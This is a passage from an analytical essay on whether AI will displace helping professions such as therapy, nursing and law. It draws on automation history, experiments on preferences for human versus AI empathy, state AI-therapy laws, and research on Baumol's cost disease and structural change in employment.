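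The second reason closely resembles the argument made for the helping professions today. The machine did the routine part of the work, and the person's job came to consist of the human part.

Bank teller jobs have since declined. Bessen's figures end around 2010, when smartphones were spreading. Customers could soon check a balance, move money or deposit a cheque by photographing it, without leaving home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 350,000 tellers in 2023, down about two fifths from 600,000 in 2010.

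The cash machine took over part of the work done in a bank branch, so the branch and its staff remained. The smartphone gave customers a reason not to go in. Banks had relied on customers coming in for cash and deposits, and tellers talked to them about loans during those visits. The smartphone could therefore displace tellers without being better than them at explaining a loan or calming a worried shopkeeper.

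### Health care and computers

Among jobs that plainly help people, health care has the best data on employment growth alongside better tools. In Bessen's comparison of broad groups of occupations between 1982 and 2012, the number of health-care jobs grew faster than the labour force as a whole, and more than half of health-care workers used a computer at work by 2001.

The growth in health-care jobs as computers spread is encouraging but not very informative. Computers took over records, billing and scheduling, and nobody expected them to do the nursing. An ageing population would have raised demand for care anyway. Pay gains were also unequal, since the top tenth of wages in health-care occupations rose much faster than the median. Bessen thinks a minority of workers learned valuable skills with the new technology while the average worker did not.

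He also wrote in 2015 that computers lacked the bedside manner to guide patients through difficult medical choices and that computer scientists did not expect them to acquire it soon. Computers have since acquired it, at least in writing. Health care therefore shows that jobs can grow when machines take over the paperwork around care, but it can't show what happens when machines can also do some of the talking with patients.

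### Why some workers kept their jobs longer

Bank tellers lasted decades longer after cash machines arrived than local telephone operators did after the dial, largely because cash machines did only part of what tellers did. The dial connected a local call from start to finish, so operators had nothing left to do on those calls. In the previous section's terms, a local call was a job with a single task.

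But smartphones let customers solve their problem another way, so they stopped coming in for the teller's remaining tasks, even though machines hadn't taken those over one by one. Exposure scores can easily miss this because they measure whether a machine could do each task as the worker does it. A score for tellers in 2005 might have correctly rated "build a relationship with a small business owner" as safe without reflecting the risk to the job itself.

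The same thing could happen to some helping professions but not others. A therapist's clients can type to a chatbot at midnight, and a person with a simple legal question can ask one before looking for a lawyer. Therapists can lose clients this way even if no machine does what they do in a session. A frail man who needs help getting out of the bath has no such alternative, and a family under investigation by child protection can't choose one because the court wants a social worker's report.

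Growing demand helped workers in some cases, but not reliably. It kept tellers employed as long as banks opened new branches to meet it. For operators and weavers, growth also made the work more expensive to do by hand, which gave employers more reason to mechanise. The optimistic version of premise 4 assumes that people will meet the extra demand, but for cloth and telephone calls they did so only for a while.

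Job losses were easier to bear when change was slow. The power loom took about forty years to go from its first commercial use to producing 95% of cotton cloth, and the dial took about sixty to reach every telephone in AT&T's network. Many operators left every year anyway, so AT&T could shrink its workforce partly by not replacing them, and girls still at school could plan for other work. Yet for an operator of 30 whose city had just switched, the change was sudden. Software also spreads faster than telephone exchanges, which each took years to prepare. If AI displaces entry-level office workers as quickly as Amodei has warned, few young people would have time to choose another career. This matters most in professions such as medicine and law, which require years of training before they start work.

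Dealing with people all day did not protect telephone operators or bank tellers from automation. Callers wanted to reach someone else, and AT&T, not its customers, decided when to automate, usually raising its rates when it did. Bank customers had a choice for years, because branches stayed open while the apps improved. Most conversations with tellers happened only because customers had to go to the bank, and many customers avoided the trip once they could. Therapy clients come for the conversation itself, so neither case settles whether they would choose a machine instead.

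## Whether people will insist on a human

Under Premise 3, patients and clients, or the law, will require a human even where a machine does the work well. Patients and clients often have a choice, whereas telephone callers never got to choose between an operator and a dial, and many bank customers talked to tellers only because they needed cash.

People might insist on a human for three different reasons. A client may value human involvement itself, so that the same words are worth less to her if a machine wrote them. She may distrust machines for now, perhaps because a chatbot once gave her a made-up answer. Or the law may require a human, whatever she thinks. Distrust should fade if machines keep improving, and legislatures can change laws. Only the value people place on human involvement itself could protect a job however good machines become.

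Imas's *What will be scarce?* defines the relational sector as goods and services that lose value to the buyer if no human is involved. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and clergy. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of it. He gave Patel the example of a doctor who fills in insurance forms, phones drug companies and talks to patients. Software could do the forms and calls, and the job would still be relational if patients would pay extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them through it.

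The definition depends on what buyers want, so nobody can tell from a list of tasks which jobs meet it. Imas admits that the data don't exist yet. He wants economists to ask people, task by task, what they would pay for a service with and without a human.

### Objections on principle

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate distrust of AI from objections on principle. They asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated a sample of jobs twice, once for AI as it was and once for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and cost less. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper one, so much of the resistance was distrust rather than objection on principle.

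About 12% of occupations stayed off limits however good the AI was. Friis and Riley also measured how morally wrong people found the use of AI in each job, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are some of the highest and lowest scores listed in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), rounded to one decimal place:

| Occupation | How wrong people found the use of AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.9 |
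| Childcare workers | 5.9 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.6 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.6 |
| Athletes | 5.5 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.5 |
| File clerks | 2.2 |

This helps therapists, whose work consists of conversation, which machines now do well. It also helps explain why few people expect AI to replace judges, even though judges don't help either party. The public seems to want a human to do the judging. But the off-limits group also includes artists and funeral directors, while people were only ambivalent about automating the work of sports medicine physicians. Helping someone with a problem is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this protection.

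The score for switchboard operators is a reason to be cautious about the other scores. Telephone companies once hired women for their pleasing voices, and hardly anyone today minds that a machine connects the call. Nobody ran this survey in 1920, so we don't know whether callers objected at first and then got used to it. Riley makes a similar point about his own results in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by SUFE, a Shanghai university. He says that answering hypothetically is easy and that people may feel differently once automation actually happens.

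The survey also measured something closer to policy support than to what people would do themselves when booking and paying for an appointment.

### The same words under a different label

A better test is to give people the same text and change only what they believe about its author. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes two earlier experiments like this. In one, AI wrote all the sympathetic replies, and the researchers randomly labelled them "human" or "AI". People rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic. The more they suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI to edit the reply, the less empathetic they found it.

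In the other experiment, people described a difficult situation and got a reply from either a person or an AI. Each kind of reply was labeled as human for some people and as AI for others. The AI's replies did better on every measure, including whether people felt heard and understood, but labeling them as AI reduced that advantage.

Art shows the same pattern. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked identical paintings less and thought them less beautiful and less profound when told a machine had made them. This happened even when people said they could not tell AI paintings from human ones. In one experiment, people rated an image without knowing who made it, then lowered their rating after learning it was AI-made.

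So people do care who wrote a reply, but the label doesn't always change which reply they prefer. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to strangers' personal stories. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and AI also did better than human writers when the raters knew which replies were which. These raters were bystanders, though, and someone in real distress may care more about who is answering.

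The label experiments also can't show whether the penalty will last, because readers could give a reply a lower score for different reasons. A reader who sees "written by AI" may feel that sympathy from something without feelings is worthless, and better writing wouldn't change that. Or she may expect AI replies to be generic and read this one as generic, an expectation that a few good experiences could correct.

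### What people choose

Wenger and colleagues then let people choose between sympathy from a human and sympathy from an AI. Participants imagined a painful situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a sympathetic reply that actually came from that source. In the first experiment, 152 people each did this twenty times.

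They chose the human deck 57% of the time. In two further experiments with students, the figures were 58% and 62%. A fourth experiment used situations from the participants' own lives. Participants knew they would receive real replies to some of these, and they chose a human 58% of the time.

These preferences are weak. Someone who insisted on a human would choose the human deck every time, but on average people picked AI in about two rounds out of five. They also rated the AI replies higher, by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. When the human replies were selected for quality and included some by crisis responders, the AI's lead in empathy shrank to 0.2 points. Skilled helpers may therefore be less exposed to this competition than average ones.

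A common explanation for why people value human care is that the effort it takes shows that the helper thinks they matter. Wenger and colleagues found that perceived effort did make people feel more cared for, but their participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or with another participant. Across three studies, between 63% and 76% chose the chatbot.

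The difference between the two sets of results probably comes from what people expected the human to do. In the card experiments, the human only wrote a reply. Shi and colleagues offered participants a live conversation with a stranger, who might judge them. Participants expected a human to be more supportive than the AI but also much more judgemental. Those who chose the AI thought it much less judgemental than a human, while those who chose a human saw no difference.

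#### After the conversation

In two of the studies, Shi and colleagues then assigned people at random to a five-minute text chat with a human or an AI, so many did not get the one they had asked for. The AI got better ratings than the humans only from people who had wanted an AI, although an automated check found its replies equally empathetic to those who had wanted a human. Part of the advantage that earlier experiments found for AI or for humans may therefore come from what clients already preferred.

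Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues stress that using AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but their own counts seem more encouraging for human helpers. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one at the start, so that group's preference hardly changed. Among those assigned to a human, who had just found the stranger much less judgemental than they feared, the share who preferred AI fell from about 62% to 46%.

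A longer study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI points the other way. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. (People could pick both.) Among those assigned to talk about personal matters, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%, but it didn't rise among those assigned to impersonal topics.

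That study also gives a fairer idea of people's initial preferences, because its question didn't say that the human would be a stranger. Many participants probably had a friend, a partner or a therapist in mind, and four in five said they would choose a human. Most still did after a month, but the preference had shifted by several points, so it is not a fixed part of human nature, and some people have now been talking to chatbots for years. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to.

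#### People who would rather have a machine

Many people with a problem don't want another person to know about it. A man who has lost his savings to gambling may find it easier to tell a chatbot how much he lost than to tell a counsellor. The same may be true of a teenager with a question about sex, or a new mother who doesn't love her baby. Helpers deal with the problems people are ashamed of, so it can be an advantage not to have a human involved.

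Shi and colleagues' participants thought that an AI would keep their secrets better than a stranger would, but *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that worries about privacy pushed some people towards therapists. It also found that people who thought therapists were affordable were more likely to intend to see one. People who can't afford a therapist often have to choose between a chatbot and no help at all.

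People can also prefer a human and still use AI. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers from AI models with answers from therapists, and the AI answers got higher ratings. Nobody strongly preferred the AI, and 76% of participants said they would rather take their questions to a human therapist, but over 40% said they were likely to use AI for such questions. A chatbot is free and available outside office hours. If enough clients behave this way, therapists could lose a lot of work to AI even though almost none of their clients prefer it.

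These experiments are all about comfort and mental health. People may care less whether a tutor or financial adviser is human, because pupils mainly want to pass and clients mainly want the money. For doctors, the best evidence so far is what people say they would support.

### T-shirts and art prints

In most of the experiments above, choosing a human cost the participants nothing. Imas has evidence from people who spent real money, though they were not buying help.

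In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász offered 118 people in a laboratory the chance to buy a custom T-shirt. Each person wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid more than that price bought a shirt at that price. Bidders had no reason to lie, because their bid affected only whether they bought the shirt, not what they paid. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude some of the group from bidding. There were enough shirts for everyone who was left, so the exclusion did not make the shirt harder to get.

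The median bid was $2.50 when everybody could take part and $5 when some people could not. In a second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions for a single shirt. Excluding people at random raised bids more than excluding those who had said they wanted the shirt least. People seem to value a thing more when somebody else wants it and can't have it.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Imas thinks this happens because anything made with AI seems reproducible, however few copies the seller promises. He described the result more strongly to Patel, saying that the number of copies made no difference for the AI print.

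I'm not sure how much this applies to nursing. The 44% measures the value of owning the only copy, and a patient doesn't want a nurse more because other patients don't have one. Exclusivity does matter in some helping work, such as private tutoring or an appointment with a famous surgeon, but it raises pay for the people at the top and does little for an ordinary ward nurse or a teacher with a class of thirty.

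The comparison works better for time than for copies. A therapist who spends an hour with one client can't spend that hour with anyone else, while a chatbot can talk to a million people at once. A client may value being the person the therapist is listening to. This is closer to the basic preference for empathy and connection that Imas described to Patel. That preference is plausible, but the T-shirt evidence doesn't test it. The label experiments come closer, and they show a modest human premium.

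Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per shop. The example deserves some weight because Starbucks is spending its own money. However, its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited "handwritten notes on cups", ceramic cups and "the return of great seats", and only the first of these needs a human.

### The tireless therapist and the sick child

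The economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if machines were good enough. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he models an economy in which AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power. He uses two thought experiments to answer the objection that a therapist's human touch may be impossible to copy.

If an AI could do everything the best therapists in the world do, was available at any hour, knew you perfectly and never got tired, would you still insist on a human? If an AI using vast amounts of computing power could diagnose and treat illness, would you keep a sick child away from it because it lacks the human touch?

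Restrepo concludes that enough computing power may make up for any shortfall in a machine. If an AI matches a human doctor's skill but patients still miss the human, he treats the missing touch as an extra cost, that of the computing power needed to make the AI's care good enough for patients to stop minding. If that is too expensive to be worth it, the human keeps the job, but only because of the price.

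The sick child is the stronger example. Nearly every parent would choose the machine, because they care most about the child getting well. I suspect this includes most of those who told Friis and Riley that automating certain jobs is morally wrong. But in the example the parent has to choose between the machine's medicine and a human's comfort, and a hospital could offer both. The AI could choose the treatment while a nurse holds the child's hand. Imas's account of the doctor allows for this. A human would still be in the room, though perhaps for ten minutes instead of an hour.

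Therapy is a harder case because people go for different reasons. A client who wants her panic attacks to stop is in the same position as the parent, and she should take whichever therapist stops them. Another client wants to tell somebody what was done to her as a child and see that the person doesn't turn away. A machine can't give her that, however good it is at therapy, because she wants another person to know. The widow who asks for a visit from a priest probably wants something similar. When Restrepo writes "from a functional point of view", he assumes that all clients are like the one with panic attacks, but nobody knows how many are.

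Imas compares human workers to horses. People replaced horses with engines because they cared only about the transport. He told Patel that his argument works only if a human "is not a horse", meaning that a service loses value when a machine replaces the person. He accepts that the argument fails if that loss is too small or occurs in too few jobs. Horses still work in racing and riding schools, where customers want a horse, but that is a small fraction of the work they once did.

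#### What a preference has to pay for

People who prefer a human may still choose a machine, because the human usually costs more. A client might be willing to pay $40 more for an hour with a human therapist than for an equally good hour with a machine. If the human charges $150 and the machine $120, she picks the human. If the machine's price falls to $10, the gap becomes $140 and she picks the machine, even though her preference for a human is as strong as before.

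As machines get cheaper, the extra amount clients will pay for a human has to cover nearly all of the human's fee. If the machine is also better at the job, that amount has to make up for the difference in quality too. The 58% who picked a human card did so when both options were free. With a $140 difference in price, the figure would surely be much lower, except among the well-off.

For many patients, an insurer or the state pays some or all of the price. This protects human helpers as long as the insurer keeps paying for them. But the insurer can also decide whether patients get a human, much as AT&T decided for its callers. The $140 matters to the insurer, which doesn't itself experience the loss of human contact.

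### Licences and AI therapy laws

The law can keep a human in a job even if every client would prefer an AI. States license doctors, lawyers and therapists, and a company that sells the services of an unlicensed practitioner can face penalties. Until recently, these rules did not specifically address AI.

US states have moved fastest on therapy. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists can still use AI for scheduling and notes, but it may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and a therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, forbids companies to claim that an AI can provide mental health care. It also stops public schools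 from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Utah's House Bill 452, from the same year, is milder and requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 489 has barred AI products from implying that a licensed clinician is giving the medical advice. The state's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) allows lawyers to use generative AI but leaves them responsible for the result.

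These laws protect the professions less than they appear to, because clients can still bypass the professionals, as bank customers did with their phones. The Illinois act stops companies from selling an AI therapist, but people there can still tell a general chatbot about their divorce. An AI can't appear in court as a lawyer, but people can represent themselves and draft the papers with any software they like.

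A rule that requires a human signature protects few jobs if one person can sign for many cases. A doctor who only has to approve an AI's decisions could handle far more patients in a day than one who makes the decisions herself.

Such rules can also change quickly. Utah regulated mental health chatbots in 2025, and less than a year later, in January 2026, it began to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor approving each one, after doctors had checked the first 250 in each class of drug. State rules also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

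Rules requiring a human will probably be relaxed first in professions with shortages. If patients wait six months for a psychiatrist and an AI does as well in trials, banning the AI leaves people untreated, and legislators will get complaints. The professions will lobby to keep the bans, and a few well-publicised deaths blamed on AI would strengthen their case. Liability is less of an obstacle than it looks, since a company could insure itself against its AI's mistakes much as hospitals insure themselves against their doctors'.

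The most effective legal protection may come from older staffing rules that have nothing to do with AI. States set a minimum number of staff for each group of children in licensed childcare centres, and California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical wards. These rules require a number of staff rather than a professional's sign-off, so better software doesn't reduce how many people an employer has to hire. Therapists and lawyers have no equivalent staffing minimums.

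## How work moved toward services

Staffing rules and loyal clients can keep a human in a job, but the number of jobs also depends on how much help people buy. The best evidence that people will buy more help (premise 4) comes from the history of whole economies.

About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today, according to Imas. Americans eat more than they did then, but there is a limit to how much anyone can eat, so as farming became more productive, food got cheaper and took a smaller share of people's incomes. Workers moved into factories and then into services. Many other countries have followed the same path as they grew richer, with manufacturing growing and then shrinking while services kept growing.

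Services include shops, banks, restaurants and trucking as well as the helping professions, but helping jobs have been among the fastest growing. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) lists teachers, nurses, therapists, physicians and lawyers, along with managers and economists, among the professional and managerial jobs that grew fastest in the United States between 2000 and 2012.

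### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) is the classic explanation of why services that machines can't speed up become more expensive even as more people work in them.

In an imaginary economy of 100 workers, 50 make goods and 50 give care. Each week, a goods worker makes one crate and a carer looks after one patient. Then better machines let each goods worker make ten crates a week, while a carer can still look after only one patient. People now buy twice as many goods as before.

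| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crates of goods made each week | 50 | 100 |
| Workers making goods | 50 | 10 |
| Workers giving care | 50 | 90 |
| Price of a week of care | 1 crate | 10 crates |
| Care's share of all spending | 50% | 90% |

Care costs ten times as much because a carer could now earn ten crates a week making goods, and her employer has to match that even though she has not become any faster or better at her job. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, and the usual real example is live music. Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four players about 40 minutes in both 1826 and 2010, but Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in a passage reproduced by Quotables (2019), calculate that the labor in a performance was 23 times as expensive in 2010, measured by the other things people had to give up for it.

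Helland and Tabarrok think "disease" is the wrong word, and the example shows why. People end up with twice as many goods and 1.8 times as much care. Buying the old quantities would now take 550 crates of their weekly income of 1,000. *Baumol’s Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) finds strong evidence for Baumol's predictions, and notes that he thought growing economies could afford to spend an ever larger share of their income on health care and education.

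The example is also optimistic about pay, because it assumes that carers can always leave for the factory. If the factory isn't hiring, care employers have less reason to match its wages, and care could get 40 new workers without a tenfold raise. The example also assumes that everyone else's pay rises tenfold. A worker whose pay only tripled would have to work more than three weeks, instead of one, to buy a week of care. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses what to do about poorer people who can't afford personal services for this reason.

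The shift to 90 carers depends on people wanting only twice as many goods. If they had wanted ten times as many, 50 workers would still be making them and nobody would have moved into care.

### Richer people buy different things

People might buy more care and relatively few extra goods for two reasons. The first is that goods are a poor substitute for care. Few people give up their nurse because shirts are cheap, so most keep buying care at the higher price. Economists call this the price effect. The second is the income effect. As people get richer, they want to spend a larger share of their money on care, whatever its price.

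The strength of the price effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between two things when their relative price changes. If it equals one, people always spend the same share of their money on each, and the number of carers in the example would stay at 50. *Structural Change With Long‐Run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) estimates it at 0.57 for farming, manufacturing and services. In the example, that gives 73 carers if people's tastes don't change as they get richer. (People would buy 10^0.57, or 3.7, times as many goods relative to care, so 27 workers would be making them.) An income effect would have to account for the other 17 carers.

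To separate the two effects in real data, Comin and colleagues used figures from 39 countries since the Second World War, from Ghana to the United States. For each country and year, their model predicts the number of workers in services relative to manufacturing:

log(services workers / manufacturing workers) = (1 − σ) × log(relative price of services) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) × log(real consumption) + a constant for each country

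Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ε measures how strongly demand for services grows with income, compared with demand for manufactured goods. The constant accounts for lasting differences between countries. Prices and incomes didn't move together everywhere, which makes it possible to estimate how much each mattered.

Comin and colleagues then let prices and incomes vary one at a time. Price changes alone reproduced 27% of the predicted variation within countries, and income changes alone reproduced 84%. These add up to more than 100% because the two effects are not independent. Comin and colleagues settled on a lower figure for income, 73%, which is the share that prices alone could not reproduce. For farm work relative to manufacturing, income changes accounted for 98%. The figure of over 75% that Imas and others quote comes from an earlier version of the paper.

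The percentages are shares of the change that the model predicts, and the model reproduces only 57% of the overall variation in services employment relative to manufacturing, so they don't mean that rising incomes caused three quarters of the growth in services. In the richer countries alone, prices accounted for a larger share, 36%. The economist Timo Boppart, using US data, had found that prices and incomes mattered about equally. His model assumes that buyers respond less to prices as they get richer, and Comin and colleagues show that this assumption automatically gives prices a bigger role. The exact split depends on the model, but income effects are large in both.

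The size of the effect differs between rich and poor countries. Income elasticity measures how fast spending on something grows as people get richer, and Comin and colleagues estimate it from total spending. For the average American household, it is 0.37 for food and other farm products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. A household that spends 10% more overall therefore spends about 12% more on services. Their estimates for services in 2000 are 1.29 in Tanzania and 1.04 in the Netherlands. Services already fill most of a Dutch budget, so spending on them can't grow much faster than the budget.

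Rich people show no sign of losing their taste for services relative to goods, though. The estimates were similar for American households above and below the median income, and for households in India. Imas cites a 2022 US government survey in which the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and a much larger multiple on restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer finds that richer households' spending is similarly tilted toward labor-intensive goods and services in general.

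Services include restaurant meals and concerts as well as nursing, so this evidence doesn't show that people want more help with their problems in particular. However, a news item from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), which helped fund the research, lists health and education as services for which demand rises strongly with income.

### Jobs that need social skills

Deming used O\*NET to sort US occupations by whether the mathematics and social skills they required were each above or below the median, and used census data to track how many people worked in each group.

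| What the job requires | Change in share of US jobs, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| A lot of mathematics and a lot of social skill | +7.2 percentage points |
| A lot of social skill, less mathematics | +4.6 |
| A lot of mathematics, less social skill | −3.3 |
| Less of both | −8.5 |

Jobs that need a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points, and their pay also grew faster. After inflation, median hourly wages rose by about 26% in jobs that need both mathematics and social skill, and by only 5.9% in jobs that need mathematics but not social skill, a group that includes many in engineering and science. If employers had been short of engineers, wages in that group should have risen quickly.

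Deming also compared two generations of Americans at ages 25 to 33, one that entered work in the mid-1980s and another in the mid-2000s. A person whose social skills were one standard deviation above average was 0.7 percentage points more likely to have a full-time job in the older generation and 3.0 points more likely in the younger one. Among full-time workers, the wage gain from social skills rose from 2.0% to 3.7%. The gain from cognitive skills fell from 20.3% to 15.1%, but it was still about four times as large as the gain from social skills.

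These results support the argument about helping professions less strongly than they first appear to. The comparison of generations measures social skills by how outgoing people said they were, which is different from how good they are at looking after someone. In Deming's theory of teamwork, social skill makes it easier for colleagues to divide up tasks according to who does each one best, which applies to management consultants at least as much as to home aides. However, he does mention that health care, teaching and legal services involve a kind of joint production between worker and client.

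Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same surveys and found that the rising return to social skills went largely to people with a college education. A home aide with only a high school diploma probably benefited little, however good she was with people.

In 2017, Deming explained the trend partly by the fact that social interaction had, "at least so far", proven difficult to automate. Computers were then still very poor at simulating conversation. They have since improved enough that his explanation no longer holds for jobs that consist of short conversations.

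### Work with new names

People moved into new kinds of work as well as existing kinds of service work. Autor, Chin and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that had appeared since 1940. Tawil's figure of three in five jobs comes from this research, but Tawil overstates the finding by describing these job titles as professions that did not exist in 1940.

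The estimate comes from an index that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. Each edition has about 35,000 occupational titles, and staff add a title when enough people report it. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and removed new titles that only reworded existing ones. "Mental-health counselor" appeared in 1970, "hypnotherapist" in 1980, "fingernail technician" in 2000 and "drama therapist" in 2018. People had counselled the mentally ill before 1970, but too few used that title for the Census Bureau to list it. A new title therefore often means an old activity has become a specialty.

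The Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each job title, so Autor and colleagues had to estimate it. If 60 of the 100 titles within an occupation are new, they assume 60% of its workers hold new titles. They tested this on 1940 records, which include individual workers' titles, and found that the number of workers in new titles rose less than proportionally with the share of titles that were new. The 60% estimate may therefore be too high.

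*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) used workers' own job titles instead. By that measure, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, according to a summary from the MIT Stone Center. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they start from different years, but the 18% is the better guide to how much new work a few decades can produce.

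Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since 1980 it has been mostly in well-paid professional jobs and, for people without a degree, in lower-paid health and personal services. New work tends to pay more than similar existing work because few people have the skills for it at first, but the advantage fades as more people learn them. This advantage is about four times as large for new work linked to technology as for other new work, which includes jobs such as mental health aide. So new kinds of caring work have provided many jobs but only a small pay advantage.

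Autor and colleagues also matched US patents to occupations to see which inventions create new job titles. New titles followed inventions that improve what an occupation produces, but not inventions that replace its workers' tasks. Over the last four decades, job losses from task-replacing inventions seem to have grown while job gains from the other kind have not, though the researchers caution that their measures are too rough to be sure. On this evidence, an AI system that only takes over therapists' sessions would create no new work for therapists.

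### Ageing, taxes and women's paid work

Care jobs grew partly because the population aged, as well as because goods became cheaper and people richer. "New Frontiers" finds that changes in the population's age structure sped up the appearance of new job titles in the occupations they affected, which helps explain the growth of new work in low-paid personal services.

Home aides benefit from growing demand for care whether it comes from rising incomes or ageing, and old people will need help whether or not AI succeeds. But according to premise 4, cheaper goods will raise demand for care, and growth due to ageing is not evidence of that.

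Women's entry into paid work is another cause. Wives and daughters used to look after most small children and frail parents at home, unpaid. As more women took jobs, families began to pay someone else for part of this care. Employment statistics count only paid work, so some of the growth in care jobs reflects care that moved out of the home, a shift that can happen only once. Women's entry into paid work explains less of Deming's results, because the return to social skills rose slightly more among men, and social-skill jobs grew strongly even when he left out management, health care and education.

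Governments also pay for much of health care and schooling, so voters and legislators decide how much of it a country buys. If the state paid for all the care in the 100-worker example, it would have to raise taxes from 50% of income to 90%. Everyone would still have twice as many goods as before, but voters would probably reject the increase. Baumol subtitled his paper "The Anatomy of Urban Crisis" because cities, which run services such as schools and police, faced a milder version of this problem.

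These causes also make the estimates from 39 countries harder to interpret. As countries get richer, their populations usually age, government spending rises, and more women take paid jobs. The model has no separate term for any of these changes, so it may attribute some of their effects to income. The household estimates have less of this problem because they compare richer and poorer families in the same country and allow for differences between households. But a family's own spending leaves out most of what its insurer and the government pay for its care.

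### If machines could do the caring

Baumol's example depends on each patient always taking up a carer's whole week. If AI and robots instead let each carer look after ten patients, and people still wanted 100 crates of goods and 90 weeks of care, 10 workers could make the goods and 9 could give the care. The other 81 would have nothing to do. People would be richer and would want more of something, but the example doesn't show that producing it would require human workers.

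Services grew during a century when machines could do very little of the work of teachers, nurses or therapists. This is good evidence that workers move to work that machines can't do, and that people with more money want more care. But it can't show how many carers people would hire if a machine gave care equally well.

The same limit applies to the income effect, although Imas rightly points out that this effect doesn't depend on care being hard to automate. Even if machines improved equally at everything, richer people would still spend a growing share of their money on the services they like most. But Comin and colleagues' model assumes that employment in each sector moves in proportion to spending there. That was reasonable when more spending on nursing meant more nurses. If the money goes to a chatbot company, though, spending on therapy can double without adding any therapists.

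Americans buy more food than they did in 1900, but almost none of them grow it now. Care work would avoid a similar loss of jobs where machines remain bad at it or where people will pay extra for a human, which gets easier as incomes rise.

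## Whether there will be enough of this work for everyone

Premise 4 is hardest to defend if AI can do every task, including caring for people. An unsolved problem creates a job only if someone will pay for a solution, and only if a human is the cheapest provider or the one the buyer prefers. The line "We won't run out of work until we run out of problems" therefore doesn't show that there will be enough jobs for people, even though nobody expects the problems to end.

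Many problems go unsolved today for lack of money. A widower who hasn't had a visitor in a month could use a paid companion, and plenty of people could do the job, but he can't afford one and the state doesn't provide one. Companies solve other problems without hiring anyone. They do far more arithmetic than they did in 1900 and employ almost no one to do it by hand. AI could make people richer and help cheaper, but it could also give buyers less reason to hire a human. The slogan holds if "work" means things that need doing, as it does for O'Reilly, but it doesn't show that anyone will be paid to do them.

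### The lump-of-labor fallacy

People who worry about running out of jobs often hear that they have committed the lump-of-labor fallacy, the false belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. When machines make cloth cheaper, buyers spend the money they save on something else that somebody has to produce. Imas told Patel that Ricardo missed this when he turned pessimistic about machines. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo was worried about, but according to Imas, a larger share of Americans of prime working age have a job in 2026 than at any time except around 2000.

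The fallacy concerns the total amount of work, not who does it. As Imas admits, people could spend the money left over on more things that machines make. In the past, whatever they bought with it needed workers somewhere. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch, pointed out in the same interview that no product's whole supply chain is completely automated yet. Even for American computers and electronics, about half of the value goes to workers. If AI and robots could mine the ore, design the chip and build the factory, some products would need no paid workers, and spending on them would create no jobs.

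### What richer people spend their money on

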